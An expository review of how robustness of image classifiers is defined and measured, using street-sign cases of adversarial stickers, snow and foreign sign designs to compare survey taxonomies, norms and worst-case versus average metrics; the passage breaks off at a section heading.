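# Neural network robustness to attacks, corruptions and distribution shift: taxonomies and evaluation

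## What is tested when a neural network is tested for robustness

A neural network's robustness is how well it keeps its performance when its input changes in a specified way. The change may be in the weather, the camera or the country, or it may be a pattern that somebody has stuck onto an object to cause an error. A claim of robustness means little unless it names the change. Much of the research concerns image classifiers, which take a picture and output one label from a fixed list. Street signs are a convenient running example because researchers have tried all of these changes on street-sign classifiers, and because a car that mistakes a Stop sign for a speed limit sign may drive straight into a junction.

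Engineers train a classifier by feeding it thousands of labelled pictures and adjusting its internal numbers, the weights, until its output mostly agrees with the labels. They then test it on pictures held back from training. The share of these unaltered pictures that it classifies correctly is its clean accuracy. In *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017) built a small network to classify the 17 most common signs in an American dataset. Its clean accuracy was 91%.

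Training and test pictures normally come from one collection, so they share a distribution, with the same signs, cameras, roads and weather in the same proportions. If $X$ is a picture and $Y$ is its correct label, $P(X,Y)$ is the probability of the two occurring together. *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (2025), a survey, defines the absence of any shift as $P^{tr}(X,Y) = P^{te}(X,Y)$, where *tr* means training and *te* means test. The 91% therefore estimates accuracy on more pictures from the same source. It may not hold for other pictures, even ones that a person would find much the same.

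### A sticker, snow and a border

Eykholt and colleagues put black and white stickers on a real Stop sign. They had computed the pattern from the classifier's weights to make it output "Speed Limit 45", and had shaped it to look like graffiti. The classifier output "Speed Limit 45" in every photograph from 15 combinations of distance and angle, and in 84.8% of the frames sampled from video taken from a car driving towards the sign. Without the stickers, it labelled the sign correctly throughout. The researchers cropped each picture by hand before classifying it, which helped the attack. With partly random cropping, the success rate fell to about 70%.

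The stickered sign is an adversarial example, an input that someone has deliberately altered, within set limits, to make the model get it wrong. These limits are part of the threat model, a description of what an attacker may change, how much they may change it, and what they know about the classifier. Here the attacker could cover parts of the sign but not its background, and knew the network completely.

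A different threat model can produce a very different result. In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) attacked the sign recognition in four commercial car models whose software they could not inspect. They computed stickers against publicly available networks and relied on the effect carrying over to the cars. They also had a different aim, which was to keep the car from registering the sign at all. Of 30 combinations of sign, attack method, source network and car, 28 showed no effect. The researchers attribute part of this to a design they found to be common in such cars, in which the system stores a detected sign until the car has passed it. A sticker meant to hide the sign therefore has to work at every moment of the approach when the system could detect it. The two results are compatible, since one concerns a bare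 classifier and a fully informed attacker, and the other a whole product and an uninformed attacker. More recent classifiers are still vulnerable. In a physical test in *Distilling Vision-Language Models for Robust Traffic Sign Perception in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), four ordinary classifiers each labelled a Speed Limit 35 sign with two printed bars on it, photographed from four distances. They were right in only 6 of the 16 cases, though one sign at four distances is a small sample.

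A corruption is a degradation of the input that is not designed against the model, such as snow, noise, blur, fog or compression. In *From Snow to Rain*, Martínez-Martínez, Brown and colleagues (2026) trained a network on 19,610 clear pictures of 14 kinds of sign and tested it on pictures with snow at five severities. Its accuracy was high on clear pictures but fell below 70% at the highest severity. Classifiers usually output a degree of confidence with each label, and this network's confidence did not fall as much as its accuracy. At the highest severity, the average gap between the two was above 30 percentage points.

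The third case, distribution shift, can occur without an attacker or bad weather. For example, traffic signs differ between countries. *TSCLIP* (2024) notes that stop signs in China, Iran, India, Turkey and Russia carry the local language, and other signs differ in their drawing. *Comparing the Machine Readability of Traffic Sign Pictograms in Austria and Germany* (Maletzky, Thumfart and Wruß, 2021) isolated the effect of the drawing by using sets of artificial sign images that were identical, down to the streaks of rain, except for the pictogram. A network trained on the German designs scored 98.85% on German signs and 82.03% on Austrian ones. A few classes accounted for much of the drop. Accuracy on the Austrian sign for trucks with trailers was 1.13%, and the network often labeled it as the sign for plain trucks.

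That drop of 17 points comes from deliberately training on one country alone, which makers of real systems would avoid. In *Traffic Sign Recognition in Autonomous Driving*, Zhao, Qi and colleagues (2026) trained 19 current models on signs from around the world. For each test, they left the test dataset out of training and, if it came from a single region, all other pictures from that region too. Average accuracy over ten such tests ranged from about 88% to 94%, depending on the model. Accuracy drops much less on signs from a new country when the training data already cover many countries.

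### What shifts

The foreign signs are a case of distribution shift, a difference between the distribution of the training data and that of the data met in use. The literature divides it further:

- In **covariate shift** the inputs change but the classes, and the rule that connects inputs to classes, stay as they were: $P^{tr}(X) \neq P^{te}(X)$ while $P^{tr}(Y|X) = P^{te}(Y|X)$. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) gives the example of a model that engineers train on daytime pictures and deploy at night. A redrawn Austrian truck sign also belongs here.
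- In **label shift** the classes occur in new proportions, so $P(Y)$ changes, but each class looks the same as before, so $P(X|Y)$ does not. A car that moves from city streets to motorways meets fewer Stop signs, and the ones it meets look familiar.
- In **semantic shift** new classes appear. Four of the 24 Austrian classes in the pictogram study do not exist in Germany, among them a warning to wrong-way drivers. Maletzky and colleagues filled the gaps with substitute designs, which means that their 82% leaves out this part of the difficulty.

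Papers use the term "semantic shift" differently. *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) treats "label shift" as another name for it. *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* defines semantic shift as a change in the relation between input and label, which is closer to what the textbook chapter *Environment and Distribution Shift* calls concept shift, a change in the definitions of the labels. *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) uses "semantic shift" to mean new classes.

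Covariate and semantic shift can also occur together. *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition* (2024) treats them as two independent axes. A classifier trained on German signs encounters both kinds of shift in Austria, where familiar signs are drawn differently and a few signs are ones it has no label for.

By these definitions, snow and the sticker are also covariate shifts, because the picture changes but the sign is still a Stop sign. *An Investigation of Visual Foundation Models Robustness* (2025) lists weather and poor image quality under distribution shift, but puts noise and blur from damaged sensors under a separate heading. The boundary between a corruption and a shift therefore depends partly on the taxonomy used.

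### How far apart two pictures are

Limits on an attacker need a unit. To a computer a picture is a list of numbers, so the usual choice is a distance between lists, which mathematicians call a norm of the difference. Take a grey picture of three pixels, with 0 for black and 1 for white:

$$x = (0.20,\ 0.50,\ 0.90), \qquad x' = (0.23,\ 0.46,\ 0.90).$$

The difference, written as $\delta$ in the literature, is $(0.03,\ -0.04,\ 0)$. The $L_2$ norm is the straight-line distance, calculated as the square root of the sum of the squared entries.

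$$\|\delta\|_2 = \sqrt{0.03^2 + 0.04^2 + 0^2} = 0.05$$

The $L_\infty$ norm is the largest single change, here $\|\delta\|_\infty = 0.04$.

A change of 0.04 in all three pixels still has an $L_\infty$ norm of 0.04, but its $L_2$ norm is about 0.07. So an $L_\infty$ limit allows a faint change to every pixel at once, while an $L_2$ limit restricts the combined size of the changes, which the attacker can spread across many pixels or concentrate in a few. When every pixel changes by the same amount, the difference between the norms grows with the size of the picture. Martínez-Martínez and colleagues used an $L_\infty$ limit of 8/255, about 0.03, in one of their training methods. Their 32-by-32 colour pictures each hold 3,072 numbers, and shifting every number by the full amount gives an $L_2$ distance of about 1.7.

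Neither norm matches human judgement of likeness very well. If the white pixel in $(0, 1, 0)$ moves one place to the left, the $L_\infty$ distance is 1, the maximum, though a person would see the same dot, slightly moved. *A Survey of Neural Network Robustness Assessment in Image Recognition* (Wang, Ai and colleagues, 2024) reports the same objection from researchers who study rotation and scaling and prefer to measure a rotation by its angle. Snow and stickers also change some pixels a great deal, so small norm limits describe faint tampering with an image file better than they describe changes to a street scene.

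### The same answer, the right answer and no answer

With a distance in hand one can define robustness at a single picture. Let $f$ be the classifier and $f(x)$ the label that it outputs for picture $x$. The classifier is locally robust at $x$, within distance $\epsilon$, if

$$\|x' - x\| \le \epsilon \ \Rightarrow\ f(x') = f(x) \quad \text{for every } x'.$$

In words, it gives the same label everywhere within distance $\epsilon$ of $x$.

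The claim is hard to check because it covers every neighbour of the input. If a colour value can take 256 levels and may move by up to 8 levels either way, a picture of 3,072 values has up to $17^{3072}$ neighbours, a number with about 3,780 digits. Testers can refute the claim by finding one neighbour that the network labels differently, but a failed search doesn't prove it.

The definition also doesn't require the label to be correct, so a program that outputs "Stop" for every picture is locally robust everywhere. Robust accuracy accounts for correctness by measuring the share of test inputs that the model classifies correctly under every change the threat model allows. A classifier that uses more than one label cannot be locally robust at all points, because a picture close to the boundary between two labels has neighbours on the other side. Wang, Ai and their co-authors describe one remedy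 in their survey, which is to add a label that stands for a refusal to answer and fills a strip between the regions of the ordinary labels.

Refusing to predict matters for unfamiliar data in general. We can fairly expect a model to classify a Stop sign in the snow, because the sign has a correct label. The German list has no correct label for the Austrian wrong-way sign, so any ordinary output is an error. According to *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection*, the model should make no prediction in such a case. A detector is then needed to identify these inputs. Karunanayake, Gunawardena and colleagues (2024), in *Out-of-Distribution Data*, define this detector as a second function $g$, with $g(x) = 1$ if $x$ comes from the training distribution and $g(x) = 0$ if it does not.

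Accuracy tests and detection tests can score the same behaviour differently. A system that declines to label every snowy picture could be a perfect detector of snow, yet score zero on an accuracy test that requires a label. Whether a driver wants a correct label or a warning depends on whether anyone is ready to take the wheel. Confidence scores can't always replace a separate detector, because in the snow experiment the network stayed confident while its accuracy fell.

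### Average case and worst case

Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019) compare two measures of robustness in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, which introduced the ImageNet-C benchmark of corrupted pictures. Both measures build on clean accuracy, $\mathbb{P}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}(f(x)=y)$. This is the probability that the classifier $f$ gives the right label $y$ for a picture $x$, when the pair $(x,y)$ is drawn from the distribution $\mathcal{D}$ behind the training data.

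$$\text{Corruption robustness:}\quad \mathbb{E}_{c\sim C}\big[\,\mathbb{P}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}(f(c(x))=y)\,\big]$$

$$\text{Adversarial robustness:}\quad \min_{\|\delta\|_p<b}\ \mathbb{P}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}(f(x+\delta)=y)$$

In the first formula, $C$ is a set of corruptions, $c$ is one of them, and $c(x)$ is the picture $x$ with that corruption applied, for instance with snow added. $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over corruptions, weighted by roughly how often each occurs in the world. In the second formula, $\delta$ is a change that the attacker adds to the picture, $p$ is the norm used to measure its size (2 or $\infty$), and $b$ is the limit on that size. $\min$ means that accuracy is measured under the change that lowers it most.

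Read literally, the second formula has the attacker choose a single $\delta$ and add it to all pictures. Robust accuracy is stricter and allows a fresh change for each picture:

$$\mathbb{P}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\big(f(x+\delta)=y \ \text{ for every } \delta \text{ with } \|\delta\|_p \le \epsilon\big).$$

Suppose a test has four pictures and only three possible changes, all equally common:

| Picture | Change 1 | Change 2 | Change 3 |
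|---|---|---|---|
| A | right | right | right |
| B | wrong | right | right |
| C | right | wrong | right |
| D | right | wrong | right |

The classifier's average accuracy is 9 out of 12, or 75%. Under the second change, which is the worst, the same classifier's accuracy is 50%. If the attacker can choose the change separately for each picture, it gets only A right, and its accuracy is 25%.

With more possible changes, the gap between average and robust accuracy can grow to almost 100 percentage points. If one in a million possible changes to each picture fools the classifier, average accuracy is 99.9999% and robust accuracy is zero. Random sampling estimates the average well but would almost never find the change that fools the classifier, so worst-case testing needs attack algorithms that search for it. Both measures have drawbacks. The average depends on an estimate of how often conditions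 such as snow occur, while the worst case gives full weight to an event that may never happen unless someone causes it deliberately.

Neither formula, as written, covers foreign signs, because no function turns a German sign into its Austrian counterpart and no budget limits the difference between them. Testers instead collect new pictures, which in effect replaces $\mathcal{D}$ with another distribution $\mathcal{D}'$, and compute plain accuracy, $\mathbb{P}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}'}(f(x)=y)$.

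Hendrycks and Dietterich remarked in 2019 that many papers used "robustness" and "adversarial robustness" interchangeably. Karunanayake and colleagues class adversarial examples as a covariate shift, which groups them with other changes in the input distribution. But an adversarial test searches for the most harmful change to an image, a corruption test averages performance over common changes, and a distribution-shift test uses a new set of images. If all three measure a single property, a network that improves on one test should tend to improve on the others, and a single score might be enough for a buyer or a regulator. If they measure separate properties, a good result against attacks is no evidence of robustness to corruptions or distribution shift.

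## How the main surveys divide the subject

Surveys of robustness divide the field in different ways. Most classify errors by whether someone caused them deliberately, and others by what has changed in the data. A review of medical studies lists eight causes of problems. The choice of categories determines which studies a survey includes and which failures it can't classify.

### Attacks and everything else

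In their survey of robustness assessment in image recognition, Wang and colleagues separate deliberate attacks from changes that nobody designed. They searched more than 3,000 documents from 1975 to 2023 and analysed over 400, including 30 earlier reviews and 15 standards. The preprint came out in 2024, and the final version appeared in *ACM Computing Surveys* in June 2026.

They call the two sides adversarial robustness and corruption robustness, terms from a German technical standard. Corruption robustness here covers noise, rain, snow, ageing hardware and rotated pictures. It also covers any change in the distribution of the data between development and use, so it includes foreign street signs as well as blurred ones.

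Some tests sit badly in this scheme. Researchers may search for the rotation or the change in brightness that is most likely to fool a network. Pictures rotate and darken naturally, but the search is an attack. Wang and colleagues use the name "semantic robustness" for these tests and describe it as similar to corruption robustness but not equivalent. (The word has nothing to do with semantic shift.)

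In *A.I. Robustness*, Tocchetti, Corti and colleagues (2022) make much the same division, between adversarial and natural robustness, for AI in general. They ran 156 keyword searches and collected about 100,000 records. They cut these to 35,800 by removing duplicates and older papers, then to 1,800 by reading the abstracts. They analysed 560 of these and summarised 380 (about 370 in the 2024 journal version). During the selection, they excluded papers that require specialist knowledge, such as those on healthcare. Most of the survey classifies remedies rather than failures, grouping them by the stage of model-building at which engineers apply them, the type of model or application, and how researchers assess the result.

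Tocchetti and colleagues call robustness ill-defined, and their own general definition does not fit the way they divide the subject. They define robustness as insensitivity to errors in a model's parameters, which are its weights. But their two branches, adversarial and natural robustness, both concern changes to the input, such as stickers or snow, which leave the weights unchanged.

*Machine Learning Robustness* (Ben Braiek and Khomh, 2024) is a primer rather than a systematic review. It too separates adversarial from non-adversarial robustness, but it describes both as robustness to distribution shift. It defines a model as robust if no change within a stated range pushes its performance below the lowest level the user will tolerate. The tester must specify both the range and the level. The German-trained network that scored 82% on Austrian signs would pass if the minimum were 80% but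 fail if it were 90%. The tolerable loss depends on the use, and Ben Braiek and Khomh would allow less loss in a clinical system than in a spam filter.

Dividing by intent is harder than it could be because the surveys also include other conditions in their definitions of an attack. Tocchetti and colleagues define adversarial perturbations as imperceptible, although their introduction mentions stickers on the ground that fooled a Tesla. Karunanayake and colleagues also describe the changes as imperceptible, then give misleading road signs and markings as an example. Read strictly, both definitions exclude the stickered Stop sign. Ben Braiek and Khomh avoid the problem by also counting visible changes, such as sunglasses added to a picture of a face.

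### Proving and testing

Wang and colleagues also divide the field by method into verification, which means trying to prove that no change to the input up to some size can alter the predicted label, and testing, which means applying changes and counting the errors.

For a single picture, both are after the same quantity, the size of the smallest change that alters the label. Call it $\rho_{min}$. A proof yields a radius $\rho_{cert}$ within which nothing goes wrong, and a successful attack yields a change of size $\rho_{attack}$ that does go wrong, so

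$$\rho_{cert} \le \rho_{min} \le \rho_{attack}.$$

Suppose a verifier proves that no change with an $L_\infty$ norm of up to 0.01 alters the label, and an attack finds a change of norm 0.04 that does. The smallest harmful change then has a norm between 0.01 and 0.04. A better proof raises the lower bound, and a better attack reduces the upper one.

An attack at 0.04 shows that one change of that size alters the label, but many others, such as slightly brightening the whole picture, may not. Wang and colleagues therefore go too far when they state that every change larger than $\rho_{attack}$ alters the label.

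*An Investigation of Visual Foundation Models Robustness* shows in a small experiment how far the upper figure can mislead. It tests a large image classifier on ten classes from ImageNet, a big collection of labelled photographs. The classifier got every unaltered picture right. A single-step attack cut its accuracy to 89.4%, which on its own would have suggested that the network was fairly robust, but a many-step attack with the same limit on the size of the change cut it to 8.4%.

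Verification doesn't have this weakness, but it takes a lot of computation. Some methods compute $\rho_{min}$ exactly. For networks built from the common ReLU unit, which outputs zero for any negative input, this problem is NP-complete, meaning that no known method is fast in all cases. Exact methods therefore work only on small networks. Other methods compute a safe radius that is smaller than the true one. Statistical verification samples many changes around a picture and estimates, for example, that 99% of them are harmless, so it doesn't provide certainty. It also requires testers to assume how often each change occurs, which is hard to get right for pictures with thousands of values.

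In their summary, Wang and colleagues pair verification with attacks and testing with corruptions. The body of their survey follows this division less strictly, since it treats attack algorithms as a form of testing, and statistical verification can handle random noise. Researchers usually evaluate robustness to corruptions by computing accuracy on a benchmark, a shared, fixed set of degraded images. The survey covers only classifiers, so it excludes systems that must first find the sign in a street scene.

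### Reviews that leave attacks out

For *A Systematic Review of Robustness in Deep Learning for Computer Vision*, Drenkow, Sani and colleagues (2021) excluded every paper that deals only with attacks. They searched an engineering database for work from January 2012 to July 2021 and kept 53 studies that either propose a way to make vision networks more robust or test a vision network on degraded images. Although their search terms did not include "adversarial", nearly half of the studies they excluded were about attacks alone.

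They exclude attacks for several reasons. Other reviews had already covered them. Attackers design changes for a particular model, whereas natural changes such as snow don't depend on the model. The usual norm limits also suit natural changes poorly, since salt-and-pepper noise, which turns scattered pixels black or white, immediately exceeds them. Finally, researchers can't know whether a defence against attacks also helps against corruptions without testing it on them.

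Their counts describe a narrow field:

| What Drenkow and colleagues counted | Number of studies |
|---|---|
| Task | 38 on image classification, 4 on object detection, 2 on segmentation (labelling every pixel), the rest on other tasks |
| Source of the corruption | 25 sensor (noise, blur), 9 environment (rain, lighting), 7 rendering (compression, filters), 13 a combination |
| Measure, in the 38 classification studies | 28 plain accuracy, 7 mean corruption error, 2 robustness score, 1 precision of the top answer |
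| Corruptions in the training data | 18 included them, 33 did not |

A study can count under more than one source. Mean corruption error is calculated by dividing a network's error on each corruption type by that of a reference model, here an early network called AlexNet, and then averaging the results. The robustness score is accuracy on corrupted pictures divided by accuracy on clean ones, so a network with 60% accuracy on corrupted pictures and 90% on clean ones scores 0.67. Drenkow and colleagues object that these measures weight every corruption equally, although some conditions are far more common than others and some do more harm.

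Of the 18 studies that trained on corruptions, 10 appear to have tested on the same ones. Drenkow and colleagues consider this unfair, and the studies they reviewed support this view. Training on one type of noise preserves accuracy on that noise, but not on types absent from training. Rare real-world conditions are too numerous to list in advance, so accuracy on the corruptions used in training is a poor guide to performance on new ones. The objection applies to 10 of the 53 studies, so most of the evidence is unaffected.

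That evidence was discouraging in 2021. Thirty-one studies compared several types of corruption, and noise did the most damage in 20 of them. In 11 studies, accuracy under noise stayed more than 20% below accuracy on clean data even with the proposed remedy, and in 6 of these the gap was over 30%.

Most of the 53 studies do not formally define what they measure. Drenkow and colleagues found that Hendrycks and Dietterich's average over corruptions comes closest to a formal definition, and they provide their own framework, a causal model of how an image is produced.

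*Non-adversarial Robustness of Deep Learning Methods for Computer Vision* (Gojić, Vincan and colleagues, 2023) also leaves attacks aside. This short overview divides remedies by what engineers know about the conditions the network will face. In domain generalisation, they don't know the conditions, so they train the network on varied data and hope it will cope. In domain adaptation, they have some data from the new conditions and adjust the network to it. A carmaker preparing to sell cars in Austria, for example, could use domain adaptation if it already had pictures of Austrian roads, but would otherwise have to rely on domain generalisation. The overview covers convolutional networks but omits vision transformers, a newer design that was already competing successfully with them.

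### Sorting by what has changed

Karunanayake and colleagues classify distribution shifts by the data rather than by anyone's intentions, dividing them into semantic and covariate shifts. They place three research areas concerned with detecting unfamiliar inputs under semantic shift: anomaly detection, open-set recognition (classification with an added "unknown" option) and out-of-distribution detection. Covariate shift includes adversarial robustness, domain generalisation and the detection of odd-looking examples of known classes, such as those from a faulty sensor.

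They also rank covariate shifts by distance from the training data. Adversarial examples are the nearest, since an attacker may change each pixel only slightly. Changes of style are further away, and changes of domain are further still. Their example of domain generalisation is a self-driving car trained in one city and used in another.

Most research, they note, treats attacks and unfamiliar inputs separately. Their survey covers the work that treats them together, and they define a goal called unified robustness. With $f$ for the classifier and $g$ for the detector of unfamiliar inputs, it reads:

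$$\mathcal{UR}:\ \begin{cases} f(x+\delta)=f(x) \ \text{ for every } \delta \text{ with } \|\delta\|_p \le \epsilon, \\ g(x)=1 \ \text{ if } x\in\mathcal{D}_{in}, \quad g(x)=0 \ \text{ otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

Here $\mathcal{D}_{in}$ is the training distribution. The condition on $f$ is local robustness, and the condition on $g$ is that the detector makes no errors. Karunanayake and colleagues argue that one defence for both problems would be simpler to run and maintain than two, and that altered and unfamiliar inputs may share patterns that a single method can use.

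The formula covers less than its name implies, because it doesn't address corruptions. Suppose a snowflake changes a dark pixel from 0.2 to 1.0. The change of 0.8 is about 25 times the $L_\infty$ limit of 8/255, so the condition on $f$ doesn't apply to the pair of pictures with and without snow. The detector should reject snowy pictures if they count as unfamiliar and accept them if they count as familiar. But no condition requires the classifier to label the accepted pictures correctly, so a system could satisfy the whole formula and still get every snowy Stop sign wrong.

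The formula also omits attacks on the detector. An attacker could alter the picture of an unknown sign until the detector accepts it. Robust out-of-distribution detection, a separate goal, requires $g$ to give the right answer for every $x+\delta$ within the limit. Studies of unified robustness still report two figures, such as an error rate against attacks and a score for spotting unfamiliar inputs.

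*An Investigation of Visual Foundation Models Robustness* (2025), a wider and more recent survey, covers large image models trained on millions of pictures and reused for many tasks. It lists three requirements: robustness to distribution shifts, to noisy or spatially distorted inputs, and to attacks. Distribution shifts include new classes and new domains, and spatial distortions include changes of viewpoint and scale. The first two requirements overlap, because the survey treats weather as a distribution shift but also counts variation in the environment as a source of noise.

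### Eight meanings in medicine

Medical researchers use the word "robustness" more broadly. Balendran, Beji and colleagues (2025), in *A scoping review of robustness concepts for machine learning in healthcare*, retrieved 8,585 records, mostly from three databases, and kept 274. They based their categories on what the papers addressed. Because one paper can cover several models or types of data, they counted 526 combinations of medical speciality, data, model and robustness concept. Their percentages are shares of these combinations, not of papers.

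Eight concepts came out, which they arrange by the stage of a model's life:

- While people collect and prepare data, the trouble may be **input perturbations** such as noise or blur, **missing data**, **label noise** (wrong labels in the training set) or **imbalanced data**, where one class is rare.
- During development it may lie in **feature extraction and selection**, meaning the choice of measurements that the model uses, or in **model specification and learning**, such as the settings for training.
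- In validation and use it may come from **external data and domain shift**, for example a different hospital or scanner, or from **adversarial attacks**.

Input perturbations were the most common concept, with 142 of the 526 combinations (27%), and imbalanced data the least common, with 15 (3%). The shares of the other concepts varied a lot by type of data. Feature extraction and selection accounted for 33% of the work on image-derived measurements and 22% of the work on genetic and other molecular data. Missing data made up 20% of the work on clinical records, and label noise 23% of the work on images. Attacks accounted for 22% of the work on images and 7% of the work on physiological signals such as heart traces. Only deep-learning applications dealt with attacks, and 15% of them did, which is about 40 combinations, or 8% of the total.

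This differs sharply from computer vision, where Drenkow and colleagues' search returned many attack papers. The difference may be partly because medical researchers don't expect attackers. Balendran and colleagues write that adversarial examples do not occur in real clinical settings, since developers and testers make most of them. Ben Braiek and Khomh take the threat more seriously, and illustrate adversarial robustness with manipulated medical images that lead a model to label moles as malignant tumours.

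The percentages also depend on the search terms. Balendran and colleagues searched mainly for "robust", "noise" and "perturbation", and they acknowledge that "stability" or "resilience" might have turned up other studies. They also excluded papers that only propose a new attack, which somewhat lowers the share of attacks. More importantly, about half of the eight concepts don't involve a changed input. For example, a model can tolerate wrong labels in its training set, or perform equally well under different training settings. A hospital buying a "robust" model therefore can't tell from that word alone which of the eight concepts the maker means.

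### Snow, a sticker and a new country

The street-sign cases show how the surveys differ. Only some of them discuss street signs, so several entries below apply a survey's definitions to a case that the survey doesn't mention.

| Survey | Divides by | Snow | Sticker | New country |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | Designed or undesigned change; proof or test | Corruption | Attack | Corruption, as a change in the data distribution |
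| Drenkow and colleagues | Source of the corruption (environment, sensor, rendering) | Rare draw from the same distribution | Excluded | Distribution shift |
| Karunanayake and colleagues | New classes or new appearance | Covariate shift | Covariate shift, by an attacker | Covariate shift for redrawn signs, semantic shift for new ones |
| Balendran and colleagues | Cause, by stage of the model's life | Input perturbation | Attack | External data and domain shift |
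| Ben Braiek and Khomh | Malicious or not | Natural shift | Adversarial shift | Natural shift |
| Tocchetti and colleagues | Adversarial or natural | Natural perturbation | Attack, if visible changes count | Distribution shift, under natural robustness |
| Gojić and colleagues | Whether engineers have data from the new conditions | Distribution shift | Excluded | Distribution shift |
| *An Investigation of Visual Foundation Models Robustness* | Three requirements | Distribution shift or noise | Attack | Distribution shift |

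Some of these differences are only in terminology. For example, "natural shift" often means newly collected, unmodified pictures, but Ben Braiek and Khomh also use the term for snow. The Austrian wrong-way sign raises a more serious problem, because several of the surveys have no category for an input without a correct label. Ben Braiek and Khomh treat detecting such inputs as related to robustness but separate from it.

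### Is snow a shift?

Drenkow and colleagues disagree with most of the other surveys about whether rare conditions, such as snow, count as distribution shift. Gojić and colleagues, like Ben Braiek and Khomh, describe a street-sign classifier trained in a place where it rarely snows, and they treat a snowy sign as a shift. Drenkow and colleagues also use street signs, but they argue that if it sometimes snows in that place, snowy images already belong to its distribution, with low probability. They do count a move to a new country as a shift, because the signs, languages and landscapes change.

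One side compares the snowy picture with the training set, and the other compares it with the place where the pictures are taken. If one street picture in 1,000 from that place shows snow, a random training set of 500 pictures has a 61% chance of containing no snow ($0.999^{500} \approx 0.61$). Snow is new relative to such a training set, even though it is only rare in the place itself.

The choice has practical effects. Suppose a network correctly classifies 99% of clear pictures and 60% of snowy ones. If one picture in 1,000 is snowy, its overall accuracy is 98.96%, and the weakness hardly shows. On a test set made entirely of snowy pictures, it scores 60%. Drenkow and colleagues accept such tests as a way to emphasise rare conditions, but think the tester should also know how rare those conditions are. If the car moves to a region where half of the pictures show snow, overall accuracy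 falls to 79.5%. They would call that a shift as well, because the weather has changed, not just the selection of pictures.

A detector of unfamiliar inputs is also right to flag snow only if snow counts as a shift. If snow is a rare but ordinary event, the flag is a false alarm.

Drenkow and colleagues give the more careful account, since they require the tester to state which distribution counts as normal. But their account depends on probabilities that hardly anyone has. They found that researchers in the studies they reviewed seldom consider how likely the tested corruptions are. Until somebody measures these probabilities, comparing with the training data is the only practical option for most benchmarks, and calling snow a shift is reasonable as long as the author states which distribution it is a shift from.

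### Is an attack a shift?

Karunanayake and colleagues, like Ben Braiek and Khomh, count attacks as a form of distribution shift. So does a newer paper on choosing test inputs for neural networks, *When Ambiguity Meets Atypicality* (2026), which describes corrupted data as natural distribution shifts and attacked data as malicious ones. It applies five attack methods to images, then builds a test pool from half of the ordinary test inputs and half of the attacked ones.

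A stickered Stop sign literally meets the definition of covariate shift, but the definition ignores whether the shift depends on the network. A tester can photograph snow once and use the pictures for years to test any network. An attacker's distribution changes with the model, because after engineers retrain it, the old stickers may stop working while new ones would succeed. Measuring robust accuracy therefore requires a fresh search for attacks against each new model, and a stored set of attacked pictures can't replace that search. Drenkow and colleagues exclude attacks partly for this reason.

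Dividing the subject by intent also has limits. Karunanayake and colleagues describe the fatal crash of a Tesla near Williston, Florida, in May 2016, in which, by their account, the vision system mistook the white side of a trailer for bright sky. They call it a natural adversarial example. Nobody had altered the trailer to fool the car, so a survey that divides by intent would group it with corruptions such as snow. But as in an attack, the system made a confident error on an input that a person might well have read correctly.

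It seems best to use "shift" to describe the data and "attack" to describe how somebody chose the data. A sticker designed to fool a classifier is then both. When the data has shifted, a model may be less accurate than it was on clean data. If the shift is also an attack, testing the model on a fixed sample of pictures won't be enough to find out whether its accuracy holds.

Researchers disagree about how to bring order to the subject. Some propose a single definition of robustness that covers every kind of change, with the tester specifying the change and the tolerance. Others try to reduce the subject to one mathematical problem, in which a model has to perform well on the worst distribution in a stated set. Many who study attacks would keep them as a separate problem with its own search-based tests. Those who study corruptions mostly rely on average accuracy over a fixed list of corruptions,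 and another group gives most weight to tests on new, unmodified images.

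## One definition for every kind of robustness

A tester can ask the same question about a sticker, a snowfall and a border: how much worse does the classifier get when this one thing changes? Freiesleben and Grote (2023), in *Beyond generalization*, turn that question into a definition meant to cover all research on robustness in machine learning. The **target** is what should stay stable, for example accuracy. The **modifier** is what changes, for example the weather. The **domain** is the set of changes under consideration, and the **tolerance** is how far the target may move. The target is robust to the modifier if no change in the domain moves it by more than the tolerance:

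$$d_T\big(T,\ T|_{do(M)=m}\big)\le \alpha_T \quad\text{for all } m\in D_M$$

Here $T$ is the target, $M$ the modifier, $D_M$ the domain and $\alpha_T$ the tolerance. The function $d_T$ measures how far apart two values of the target are. For accuracy, it can be the difference in percentage points.

The expression $do(M)=m$ comes from research on causation. It means setting $M$ to the value $m$, which differs from selecting the cases where $M$ happens to equal $m$. If a tester selects the snowy images from a set of street photographs, many may come from mountain roads, where the signs are different too, so a drop in accuracy may have little to do with snow. Setting the weather means keeping the same signs on the same roads and adding snow. The Austrian pictogram study did this for the border, since its images were identical except for the drawing on the sign. The definition doesn't require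 anyone to make the change, only that the target would stay stable if someone did.

The three street-sign cases fit the definition as follows. The tolerances of 10 points are invented.

| | Sticker | Snow | New country |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target | The label for one Stop sign | Accuracy | Accuracy |
| Modifier | The surface of the sign | The weather | The drawing on the sign |
| Domain | Any black and white stickers that leave the background alone | Five severities of snow | Austrian designs |
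| Tolerance | None, the label must stay the same | 10 points | 10 points |

The German-trained network fell 16.82 points, from 98.85% to 82.03%. It is therefore robust to Austrian designs at a tolerance of 20 points, but not at 10.

The words "for all" make this a worst-case definition. If each type of corruption counts as a separate change, a network that performs well on fourteen types but fails on a fifteenth is not robust, however good its average. Hendrycks and Dietterich's average over corruptions fits the definition only if the tester treats the whole mixture of corruptions as a single change. Read literally, the formula also rules out large improvements. A network trained in fog that gains 15 points in sunshine exceeds the 10-point limit on change. Ben Braiek and Khomh avoid this problem by setting a minimum acceptable performance.

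The target can be accuracy, a single prediction, or the explanation that software gives for a prediction. The modifier can be anything that comes earlier in building or using the model, including the training data and training settings. The definition therefore covers the medical studies of wrong training labels, which a definition based on changed inputs would leave out.

### Why they want a separate concept

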